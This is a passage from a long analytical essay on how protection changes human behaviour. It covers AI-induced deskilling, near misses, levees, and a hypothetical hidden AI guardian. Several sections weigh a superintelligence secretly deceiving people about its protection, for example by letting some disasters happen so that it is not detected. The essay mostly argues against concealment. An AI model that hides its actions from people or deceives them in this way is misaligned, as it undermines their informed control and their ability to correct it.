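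In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla with Autopilot. Many quickly learned how often the reminders came. Malay Mail (2024) reports that drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, and that this mostly prevented stronger warnings. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said drivers had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". They did this because the car could detect a hand on the wheel but not whether the driver was watching the road, which is the same problem of hidden action that insurers face.

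Eating a sandwich while the car steers is probably reckless in many cases, because Pilot Assist and similar systems can't handle some common road features and other people may be hurt if the driver isn't watching. But these studies were small and did not measure crashes. In 2024 IIHS and an affiliated institute found no convincing evidence from insurance claims and crash records that partial automation prevents crashes. The systems may not add much safety, or drivers may offset what they add by paying less attention, as the Munich taxi drivers did with antilock brakes.

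### Doctors who get used to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, comparing those from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely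 on the AI and were less focused without it. They also cite a breast-screening experiment in which people detected less when they expected AI support.

The doctors' results with AI make this explanation less certain. On AI days they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than before they had AI, although that difference could be chance. Trials elsewhere had found that AI raises detection by about 8 points, so we would expect around 36%. If over-reliance explained the whole shortfall, the offset would be well above 100% even while the doctors were using AI.

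It is at least as likely that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall in detection remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment can't correct for tired or hurried doctors. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

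*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
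|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change. The ratios are adjusted for differences between doctors but not between patients. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Inexperienced doctors clearly found more with AI, but the gain did not last.

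Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish effect might therefore disappear once the doctors stop using AI. If so, they had only become less attentive while they were used to having help, and had not lost any skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unaided detection over three years, although the research team included developers of the AI. It is still unclear whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy without it.

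### Pupils with an AI tutor

People who are still learning have more to lose from skipping practice. Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues (2025) ran a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. It took place over four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another used a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*. A control group used only books and notes. All the pupils then took an exam without help.

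Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Those with the tutor did 127% better in practice and about as well as the control group in the exam. The tutor's instructions included the correct solutions, while the ordinary chatbot often made mistakes, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two groups came from the tutor withholding answers.

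The pupils were practising new material, so they had not lost a skill they once had. They also had not made a sensible decision to leave maths to a machine, because those with the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less. In another experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's speed at logic puzzles while using AI also made them look better at solving the puzzles alone than they were. A teacher who sees only work done with AI could likewise overestimate what pupils can do without it.

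### Giving up after AI help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people also stop trying. People recruited online worked on a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group could ask an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Pay didn't depend on the answers, and anyone could skip a problem. The table gives the results for those last three problems.

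| Task | People | Solved (after AI / no AI) | Skipped (after AI / no AI) | Difference in solving, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by asking the AI. Exclusions, including those for inattention, removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. The second experiment is more reliable because it tested people before the AI was available. In that experiment, the difference in solving was much smaller, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance (d = 0.10, margin of error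 −0.07 to 0.26).

Lack of practice may explain the results for fractions, since the control group had just worked through 11 or 12 similar problems. It is less convincing for reading, because few adults become better readers by answering five questions. Reduced effort may have mattered more there. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers make unaided work seem slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. But the volunteers lost nothing by skipping, so the experiments are weak evidence of how people behave when the result matters to them.

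How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. All the groups had done about equally well at the start, but the people who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task.

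### When AI helps people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found almost the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed a randomly chosen half to use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, taken without AI, the AI group scored 7.2 points higher than the control group's 56.3%. A week later, it scored 3.9 points higher than the control group's 50.0%, a difference of 0.21 standard deviations. This later gain is uncertain, because an unadjusted comparison of groups this size would have a margin of error of about ±0.27 standard deviations.

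These students knew that they would be tested and that their results affected their pay, unlike Liu's volunteers, who lost their assistant without warning. Knowing this may have encouraged them to use the AI to learn. Most asked it mainly to explain things, and the AI group spent more of its time reading and less writing. The few students who had it write for them submitted better essays at first but had no advantage a week later.

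However, people who expect a test can still learn less when a machine helps them. In research published by the AI company Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked software engineers to work with an unfamiliar programming library and told them a quiz would follow. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that engineers with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz (d = 0.74) than those without it and did not finish significantly faster. The researchers had also encouraged everyone to work quickly, which may have tempted some to let the AI do the work.

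Results from ordinary jobs are mixed too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. They also cite a study of customer-support staff whose results are consistent with lasting learning. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that board-game players with AI did better while they had it, but had no reliable advantage afterwards.

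It can make sense to leave a task to a machine and not learn it yourself if the machine will always be there and rarely makes mistakes. Few people regret being slow at long division, for example. But a pupil who never learns fractions may be unable to follow algebra later, and an engineer who doesn't understand a program may be unable to check what an AI has written.

### What users hand over to AI assistants

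Observing people who use AI for their own purposes avoids the artificial incentives of an experiment, but without a control group it is harder to tell what the AI changed. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, partly a study of its programming agent, Claude Code, which can carry out a long series of steps on its own. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

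These users seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. This may be sensible, especially if they have learned which mistakes to look for. However, people who like working this way may be more likely to keep using the agent, and a count of interruptions doesn't show how many mistakes they missed. As the agent makes fewer mistakes, its users will become more like Bainbridge's operator, who has to stay alert although almost nothing goes wrong.

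Mrinank Sharma and his colleagues (2026) looked for people handing over their judgment in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. One sign was a user asking what to say to a partner and planning to send the reply word for word. An AI classified about 1 conversation in 6,000 as having severe potential to make people act against their own values, and about 1 in 2,100 as having severe potential to distort their value judgments. Milder cases were much more common. Users tended to rate such conversations more highly than others, so they may not see this as a harm. The figures describe the risk in the conversations, not what people did afterwards.

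In a survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), office workers who trusted AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that such reports describe people's experience and don't demonstrate a loss of skill. Someone who checks a reliable assistant less may just be saving time.

### When mistakes are cheap to undo

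A machine can also protect people by undoing mistakes, including its own. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue that this may create a moral hazard for the developers of AI agents. Agents often have to guess what a user wants. Developers can make an agent ask for confirmation more often, but users find this annoying and may start approving everything without reading it. If the agent can quietly cancel a wrong booking, developers may be tempted to let it guess more often instead of asking.

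Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis and have not measured it. It concerns developers more than users, and fewer checks would not always be bad. Suppose a confirmation takes 10 cents' worth of a user's time and lowers the chance of a mistake from 4% to 2%. If a mistake costs €20, the confirmation saves 40 cents on average and is worth having. If the agent can undo any mistake for €1, the confirmation saves only 2 cents on average, and the developer is right to remove it.

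But some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending a private document to a stranger. If one mistake in ten can't be undone and costs the user €200, the confirmation saves about 42 cents and is again worth having. A developer who pays only for undoing mistakes still has no financial reason to keep it. Removing it would then be reckless, because the user would lose more than the time saved is worth.

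Bhatia and Neuman would still let agents undo mistakes, but each undo would count against the agent's reputation. They compare this to aviation, where safety programmes record near misses. They would also require an agent to be more confident before it does anything irreversible. It could guess freely about a booking it can cancel, but would have to check before paying a non-refundable deposit.

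## Protection that people do not know about

People judge danger partly by the accidents they see around them, as Wilde's drivers do, so a guardian that prevents accidents may make them less careful even if they have never heard of it. If a dam far upstream stops a river from flooding, people in the valley who don't know the dam exists may still build beside the river after thirty years without a flood. The case for hiding a guardian assumes that people who don't know about it will take as much care as people who have no guardian.

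### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. People rescued by a hidden guardian would mistake the rescue for a near miss, because they would think they had been lucky.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one. NASA managers had made a similar mistake with the space shuttle. Foam had broken off its fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and they came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia.

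In a second set of studies, participants operated a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could fail. Everyone saw the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley gave some participants an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Those participants made riskier choices. The students' pay depended on how well they did, so they had some reason to choose carefully.

Worrying less after a lucky escape can be reasonable. Suppose a driver thinks a storm is equally likely to have a 10% or a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, an overall risk of 25%. After three safe drives through such storms, she should lower her estimate to about 17%. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily thinking failure less likely. A hidden guardian would make people bolder whether they lowered their estimate of the risk or only felt safer. Those who lowered their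 estimate would be right about their chances as long as the guardian kept working.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin's *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011) also found the effect in choices about floods and hurricanes. People who had experienced a near miss chose less flood insurance and were less willing to evacuate. According to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, this was true of experts in risk and natural disasters as well as the general public.

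A study of real hurricanes was more reassuring. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes how people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but the storm hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that summer, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor influence on people's decisions. However, taking an unnecessary precaution may teach people a different lesson from taking no precaution and coming to no harm.

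In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. They found this for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people who read about a harmless near miss felt more optimistic and took fewer precautions than people who read about one with obvious bad effects. A hidden guardian that wanted people to stay careful might therefore have to let them see how close they had come to disaster, and perhaps let some of them get hurt.

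Unseen protection could make people passive as well as bold. According to Georgetown University's account of a study of airlines, success leads managers to settle into routines and look less hard for ways to make their systems safer. A government whose crises always ended well might likewise stop looking for better ways to handle them.

### Building behind a levee

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off its flood plain. The levee effect is people's tendency to build more on land once a levee protects it, so that a breach does more damage. *The levee effect along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh* (2019) points out that people may also spend more on the buildings they already have.

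Suppose a levee cuts the chance of a flood from 10% a year to 1%, and a flood would destroy €10 million of property. The expected loss falls from €1 million a year to €100,000. If the property behind the levee then grows to €50 million, the expected loss rises to €500,000 a year, which offsets 44% of the original reduction. At €100 million, the offset is 100%. The new buildings may still be worth having, because people gain from living and working there.

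Home buyers seem to notice flood defences. Beltran, Maddison and Elliott compared repeated sales of the same English homes and found that nearby defences raised prices by 1% to 13%, depending on the property and the level of risk. Some properties fell in price by 1% to 9%, perhaps because a wall spoiled the view or reminded buyers of the danger.

It is harder to show that levees cause people to build. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, one of the first attempts to measure the levee effect, defines it as the urban growth associated with levees, which can have other causes. A prosperous region will build more houses somewhere, and a levee may mainly affect where they go. Plans for building can also come before the levee. In CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk And Long Term Damage* (2016), the geologist Nicholas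 Pinter says the levees around Natomas, a district of Sacramento, were meant to encourage billions of dollars of construction, and that developers make the profits. If other people pay for the flood damage, the developers have a moral hazard even if they understand the risk perfectly.

Pinter's team also studied the Sny Island levee on the Mississippi. According to *Flood risk can be higher with levees than without them* (2016), the levee prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, but up to a third of the homes behind it face a higher risk of damage than they would without it. The risk is higher because a levee can fail catastrophically, so the finding isn't evidence that protection changed anyone's behaviour, though it does mean that a resident could be wrong to feel safer.

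People can see a levee, but they may not understand its limits. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* warns that residents may be less safe from floods than they think. If a levee has a 1% chance each year of facing a flood too large for it to hold back, the chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage is about 26%.

People under a hidden guardian would not know that they were protected or where the protection stopped. Suppose the guardian prevented nuclear wars but could not stop a laboratory from releasing a deadly virus. After a century without a nuclear war, people might conclude that dangerous technologies are usually manageable, and become careless in laboratories too. An open guardian could at least tell them what it couldn't prevent.

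### When people would notice a hidden guardian

People who keep escaping disaster may also start to suspect that someone is helping them. Suppose each crisis would end in disaster with probability d if nobody intervened, and a guardian would always prevent the disaster. After n crises without a disaster, someone who uses this evidence correctly should revise the odds that a guardian exists:

new odds = old odds ÷ (1 − d)ⁿ

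The guardian makes a record without disasters certain, whereas without it such a record has a probability of only (1 − d)ⁿ.

| Chance of disaster in each crisis | Safe crises needed to raise the odds a hundredfold | Safe crises needed to turn million-to-one odds against a guardian into even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 1,375 |
| 10% | 44 | 132 |
| 50% | 7 | 20 |

A hundredfold increase in the odds of a hidden guardian is far from proof if the guardian seemed very unlikely to begin with. In 2014 researchers at the think tank Chatham House listed 13 occasions since 1962 when someone had nearly used nuclear weapons. If each had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the fact that none did raises the odds of a hidden guardian about fourfold. Someone who had put those odds at one in a billion would now put them at about four in a billion.

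The calculation also assumes that the crises are independent and that people know how dangerous each one is. In practice, they would probably doubt the danger before they suspected a guardian. Suppose they start out 10% confident that each crisis carries only a 1% chance of disaster, give the existence of a guardian a one-in-a-billion chance, and otherwise believe that the chance of disaster is 10%. After 44 safe crises, they should be about 88% sure that crises are mild, while the probability of a guardian would still be only about 1 in 73 million.

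This makes it hard for a hidden guardian to keep people careful for long. If people don't know how dangerous crises are, they will conclude that the danger is small and take less care. If they do know, perhaps because engineers examined a missile that failed to launch and found nothing wrong with it, they will begin to suspect a guardian. They will stay careful without suspecting one only as long as they can believe they have been lucky.

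A guardian could hide better by letting some disasters happen, as Tegmark's does. If it prevented only half of the disasters, and each crisis had a 10% chance of disaster without it, an observer would need to see about 275 crises on average before the odds of a guardian rose a hundredfold. By then it would have allowed about 14 disasters. It could also hide by stopping crises from arising at all, but then the world would look safe and people would have little reason to be careful.

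A disaster that would kill everyone raises a further problem, because only survivors can count past crises. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom point out that no observer can find that their own species has already died out. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to argue that survivors tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 inhabited planets suffer a catastrophe, and only 50 of those still have inhabitants afterwards. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50 (9%) have had a catastrophe, although the true risk was 50%.

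One response is to count only what survivors would see. If half the population survives each disaster, it then takes 86 safe crises instead of 44 to raise the odds of a guardian a hundredfold. If nobody survives, no number is enough, because anyone alive to count will see a perfect record with or without a guardian. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests otherwise. A prisoner who survives shots from fifty marksmen could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, so the calculation is more reliable for disasters that leave most people alive.

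### Pretending that help is unreliable

A guardian that people knew about might pretend that it wouldn't help when things got bad, and then help anyway. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky objects that this trick did not work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive chairs of the Federal Reserve. He doesn't explain the example, but many investors came to believe that the Federal Reserve would support markets in a crash. The "constructive ambiguity" that Corrigan recommended could fail in the same way.

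The comparison is a weaker objection to a completely hidden guardian. Investors knew that the Federal Reserve existed and could watch what it did in each crisis, while people protected by a hidden guardian would not know they had one. Yudkowsky also concedes that a superintelligence might deceive people more successfully.

His other objection would apply even if the deception were perfect. He argues that people can care about what is true as well as how things feel to them, and may want "to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do". He compares this to wanting a love affair with a conscious being, not a puppet that one mistakes for a person. If people don't want to be fooled like this, a guardian that cares about them should respect that.

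In a dialogue, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that wants a man to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750, so it gives him $250. He has earned almost all of the money himself, but if he had done nothing, the AI would have given him the whole million. A second AI gives him $1,000,000 whatever he does and lets him earn another $999,750. It helps him far more, yet every dollar he earns makes him a dollar richer. One speaker therefore concludes that the second AI interferes less with his life.

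A hidden guardian that prevented nuclear war would be like the first AI. A diplomat might spend forty years trying to prevent a war that the guardian would never have allowed. If the guardian stayed hidden, she would keep working hard, but perhaps on the wrong problem. If she knew about it, her efforts to prevent war would still not be decisive, but she could switch to work that depended on her, such as curing a disease the guardian had left to humans.

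The best argument for concealment is that it may preserve effort that open help would remove. The student with a secret benefactor still studies and learns the subject. One reader commented under Yudkowsky's essay that he would lose all motivation to work if he knew the rules had been made easier for him. He may be wrong about how he would behave, but if many people reacted that way, they could lose a great deal by having an open guardian. Even the diplomat's work might be useful, because her negotiations could end smaller wars that the guardian would have ignored.

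This reply is most convincing if the guardian seldom has to act, because a few rescues give people little reason to think that danger is small or that someone is protecting them. It also depends on how much less effort people would make if they knew they were protected. The Kenyan villagers who expected twelve years of payments did not work less overall, so hiding the later payments from them would not have made them work more.

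People could partly answer Yudkowsky's objection to deception by agreeing in advance not to be told whether they had a guardian, like participants in a blinded drug trial. But they would then know that a guardian might exist, and later generations would not have agreed to this arrangement.

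## What changes when the protector is nearly perfect

Seat belts, deposit insurance and watchful parents leave people facing some risk. A guardian might remove almost all of it, in which case the care model gives different results. In that model, a person loses 100 in an accident and gives up 5 for each unit of care she takes, and a protector removes the loss with probability q. The table shows how much care she takes and how much harm she can then expect, under the same three assumptions about how well care works.

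| Chance of rescue, q | exp(−e): care, harm | 1/(1 + e): care, harm | (1 − e/10)²: care, harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0, 5 | 3.5, 22.4 | 7.5, 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.3, 5 | 2.2, 15.8 | 5.0, 12.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.6, 5 | 1.2, 11.2 | 0, 25 |
| 0.95 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| 0.99 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

On the first two curves she stops taking care at q = 0.95, because even the first bit of care then brings no net benefit. More protection can't make her any less careful, so her expected harm is 100 × (1 − q), which falls from 5 at q = 0.95 to 1 at q = 0.99. She has an accident every time, yet she is safer than ever. On the first curve the offset is 100% for every protector up to q = 0.95, but only 19% at q = 0.99.

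On the third curve, she suffers the most harm when her protector is fairly good. At q = 0.75 she suffers four times as much harm as she would alone, and she suffers less than she would alone only when q is above about 0.94. Findings about middling protectors could therefore be correct and still be wrong for a nearly perfect guardian.

The model assumes that the least careful a person can be is to take no care, but real people could also seek out danger. If rescue were 99% certain, someone might take up ten new activities that each led to an accident. Each would add 1 to her expected harm, for a total of 10. She would take them up only if each was worth more than 1 to her, so she would be choosing to be less safe.

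### Hidden action, bystanders and the Samaritan

At q = 0.99 the guardian absorbs 99% of the losses. Whether the careless person is also reckless depends on what a rescue costs the guardian. If a rescue costs 2, each accident costs the two of them about 3 in total, and on the first two curves she is right to take no care. If a rescue costs 50, the total is about 50, and some care would be well worth taking. The threshold is a rescue cost of about 4.

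A guardian that saw everything would know how careful each person had been, so it could rescue a careless person and still bill her. Unlike a seat belt, it could also protect pedestrians, which would remove most of the harm that careless drivers do to others.

The Samaritan's dilemma remains, because a benevolent guardian can't credibly threaten to let people suffer. But it matters less when helping takes few resources. In the example of the friend who won't save for his retirement, saving would cost him 3 and supporting him costs the woman 4, so his choice wastes 1. If she could support him for 0.1, his failure to save would waste nothing. A guardian that wanted people to stay capable would still have trouble, because it couldn't get them to practise by threatening to withhold rescue.

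### What could keep protection imperfect

A guardian might lack the power to stop some disasters, or arrive too late. Rescue might also use up resources that people need for other things, in which case the guardian would have to ration its help.

A protector's builders could try to make it more reliable by adding safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that different safety techniques may fail under the same conditions. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will fail together once in 10,000 times if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if they always fail under the same conditions.

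People might also trust the guardian too much. If they believe q is 0.99 when it is really 0.8, they take no care and expect to lose 1, but their true expected loss is 20. On the first curve, their expected loss with no protector would be only 5. A guardian that everyone believes to be nearly perfect therefore has to be more than 95% reliable on that curve to leave people safer than they would be without it. Openness about its limits would help.

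### A rare failure after long dependence

A guardian might work for centuries and then fail completely, after people had lost the skills to manage without it. Suppose that without a guardian the chance of a global catastrophe is 0.5% a year, or 39% over a century. The guardian prevents every catastrophe while it works. After it fails, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if people have kept up their skills and 80% if they haven't. These numbers are invented, because studies of doctors and pupils who used AI for a few months can't show how a civilisation's skills would decay.

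| Guardian's chance of total failure each year | Catastrophe within 100 years, skills kept | Catastrophe within 100 years, skills lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 55% |

People who have lost all their skills are much safer with the more reliable guardian than with no guardian, but they are in more danger with the less reliable one. They break even when the guardian fails about once in 160 years. If people keep their skills, a guardian is worth having even if it fails once in 20 years.

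People who don't know about a hidden guardian would go on dealing with crises themselves, but the practice would mislead them. Negotiators whose blunders never led to war would not find out which of their methods worked. Nor could anyone prepare for the failure of a guardian they had never heard of. People who knew about it could hold drills, much as airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators, though they would need the discipline to keep this up for generations in which nothing went wrong.

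They would also have to notice the failure. A sudden breakdown would be easier to detect than a slow decline in the guardian's judgement. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that the most consequential AI failure may be the erosion of society's ability to detect, contest and correct errors. It recommends that safety reviews assess whether an AI system strengthens or weakens this ability in the institution that uses it. Preserving this ability under a guardian would mean keeping some people able to check its work and giving them a way to object.

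### The climber and the chalk

A more radical argument is that protection can make the eventual disaster worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

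They apply this to AI with four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

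The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and his colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to reject. They don't apply the argument to all safety measures, since sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later.

An optimist would reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people, rules and devices, which limits how reliable it can get. Getting closer to perfect safety also requires ever more precise control, while causing damage doesn't require precision. And if an AI's powers to protect and to harm grow equally fast, chance will sooner or later make its power to harm the greater of the two for a while.

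Whether a guardian eventually fails depends largely on whether its risk of failure keeps falling toward zero or levels off above it. If a guardian has a 0.1% chance of failing every year, it has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 years and is almost certain to fail within 10,000. But if the chance is 1% in the first century and halves in each later one, the total never reaches 2%. The limits that Cappelen and his colleagues describe are good reasons to expect the risk to level off above zero, but they don't show at what level. If that level is low enough, people might have thousands of safe years before the guardian fails, which ought to count for something.

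Other critics object to judging safety by the first failure alone. In an example from the paper, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should obviously still save it. Cappelen and his colleagues accept this but doubt that later AI disasters are as fixed as the terrorist's plans. If a small disaster would frighten people into preventing a large one, stopping the small one could be a mistake.

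One could also soften the fall. Cappelen and his colleagues think that most such measures would run into the same limits, and might delay the failure until it was worse. But they concede that climbing with handles fixed to the rock "could be a great idea", since the handles help the climber up and also give her something to grab as she falls. For people under a guardian, practised skills and independent backup systems would serve the same purpose.

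One reader of a forum post about Cappelen and colleagues' paper asked whether the argument assumed its conclusion, and another pointed out that many safety advocates want to pause AI development, which would keep the climber near the ground. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models safety research as having lasting value, because the knowledge it produces makes every later, stronger system less dangerous. A laboratory that slows down knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at each level, so delay may raise or lower the total risk.

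The argument is a serious warning about protection that only postpones a disaster, but it doesn't favour a hidden guardian over an open one. People under a hidden guardian could also keep building more dangerous technology for as long as the guardian kept saving them, and they wouldn't know that they needed handles.

### Losing something worth having

If the protector never fails, passivity is no longer dangerous, but people may still lose their sense of purpose. The danger and the loss of purpose need different remedies, because better backup systems would not help someone whose life felt pointless.

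Yudkowsky's example of the AI that tops up a man's earnings to $1,000,000 isolates the second kind. One speaker in *Free to Optimize* objects that calling the man's efforts pointless makes his freedom depend on how the AI reached its decision, even though the AI hands over $250 either way. A reader suggested a simpler test, asking what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less, and whether the result would have changed in line with his effort.

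By that test, the AI's promise works like a 100% tax on his earnings up to $1,000,000, because the AI gives him a dollar less for each dollar he earns. The AI that gives him $1,000,000 regardless works like an unconditional income. Generous help can therefore leave people more control over their lives than a small amount of help that makes the result the same whatever they do.

It doesn't always matter if people's efforts no longer determine an outcome. Yudkowsky writes that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or an AI cured it. Few people would want nuclear war to remain possible so that diplomats could take credit for peace. The philosophers Price and Vold similarly observe that losing the freedom to keep slaves was progress. But they also fear that a morally superior machine might restrict people so skilfully that they never noticed they were living in "a well-curated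 moral zoo". Hiding the guardian would make such restrictions harder to notice and to challenge.

### Purpose when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a "post-instrumental" world, in which no practical task needs human effort. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In the shallow kind, machines do all the paid work, and people need a culture of worthwhile leisure. In the deep kind, even exercise and study are unnecessary, because tiny machines can train your muscles while you sleep and an AI can put knowledge straight into your brain.

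In *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Bostrom compares the things we have to do, such as earning the rent, to an insect's exoskeleton. They give life a shape, and he wonders what would hold people together without them. One answer is artificial purpose. Golfers could carry the ball to each hole, but they choose a goal that requires them to use a club. If practical needs no longer required human effort, people could likewise choose goals that excluded help from an AI.

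People could also give one another purposes. If your friend wants you to write her wedding speech yourself, a machine can't satisfy that wish for you. Bostrom thinks subtler reasons for acting, such as honouring ancestors or keeping up a tradition, might matter more once urgent needs were gone.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds some of this gimmicky, particularly the idea of someone pledging to be sad unless another person climbs Everest. It also doubts that sport would survive if a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift. Hammerton points out that, on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people couldn't do if their efforts were redundant. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. He also suggests that great pleasure and beauty could make up for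 less meaning, but Hammerton notes that Bostrom doesn't defend a way of weighing them against meaning.

There is a little evidence on how people respond to growing abundance. Almost a century ago, Keynes predicted that people would become four to eight times richer and scarcely need to work. Bostrom estimates in the Clearer Thinking interview that people work perhaps 25% less and have used most of the gain to consume more, partly to keep up with their neighbours. This rivalry could also keep people striving under a protector, but only while their own work could still earn them more.

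A guardian needn't create a post-instrumental world. If it prevented wars and plagues but supplied nothing, people would still have rent to pay and diseases to study. The redundancy Bostrom describes arises mainly with an AI that does everything, like Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator, and people would be just as redundant if they didn't know an AI was responsible.

### Partial help, stable rules and shoelaces

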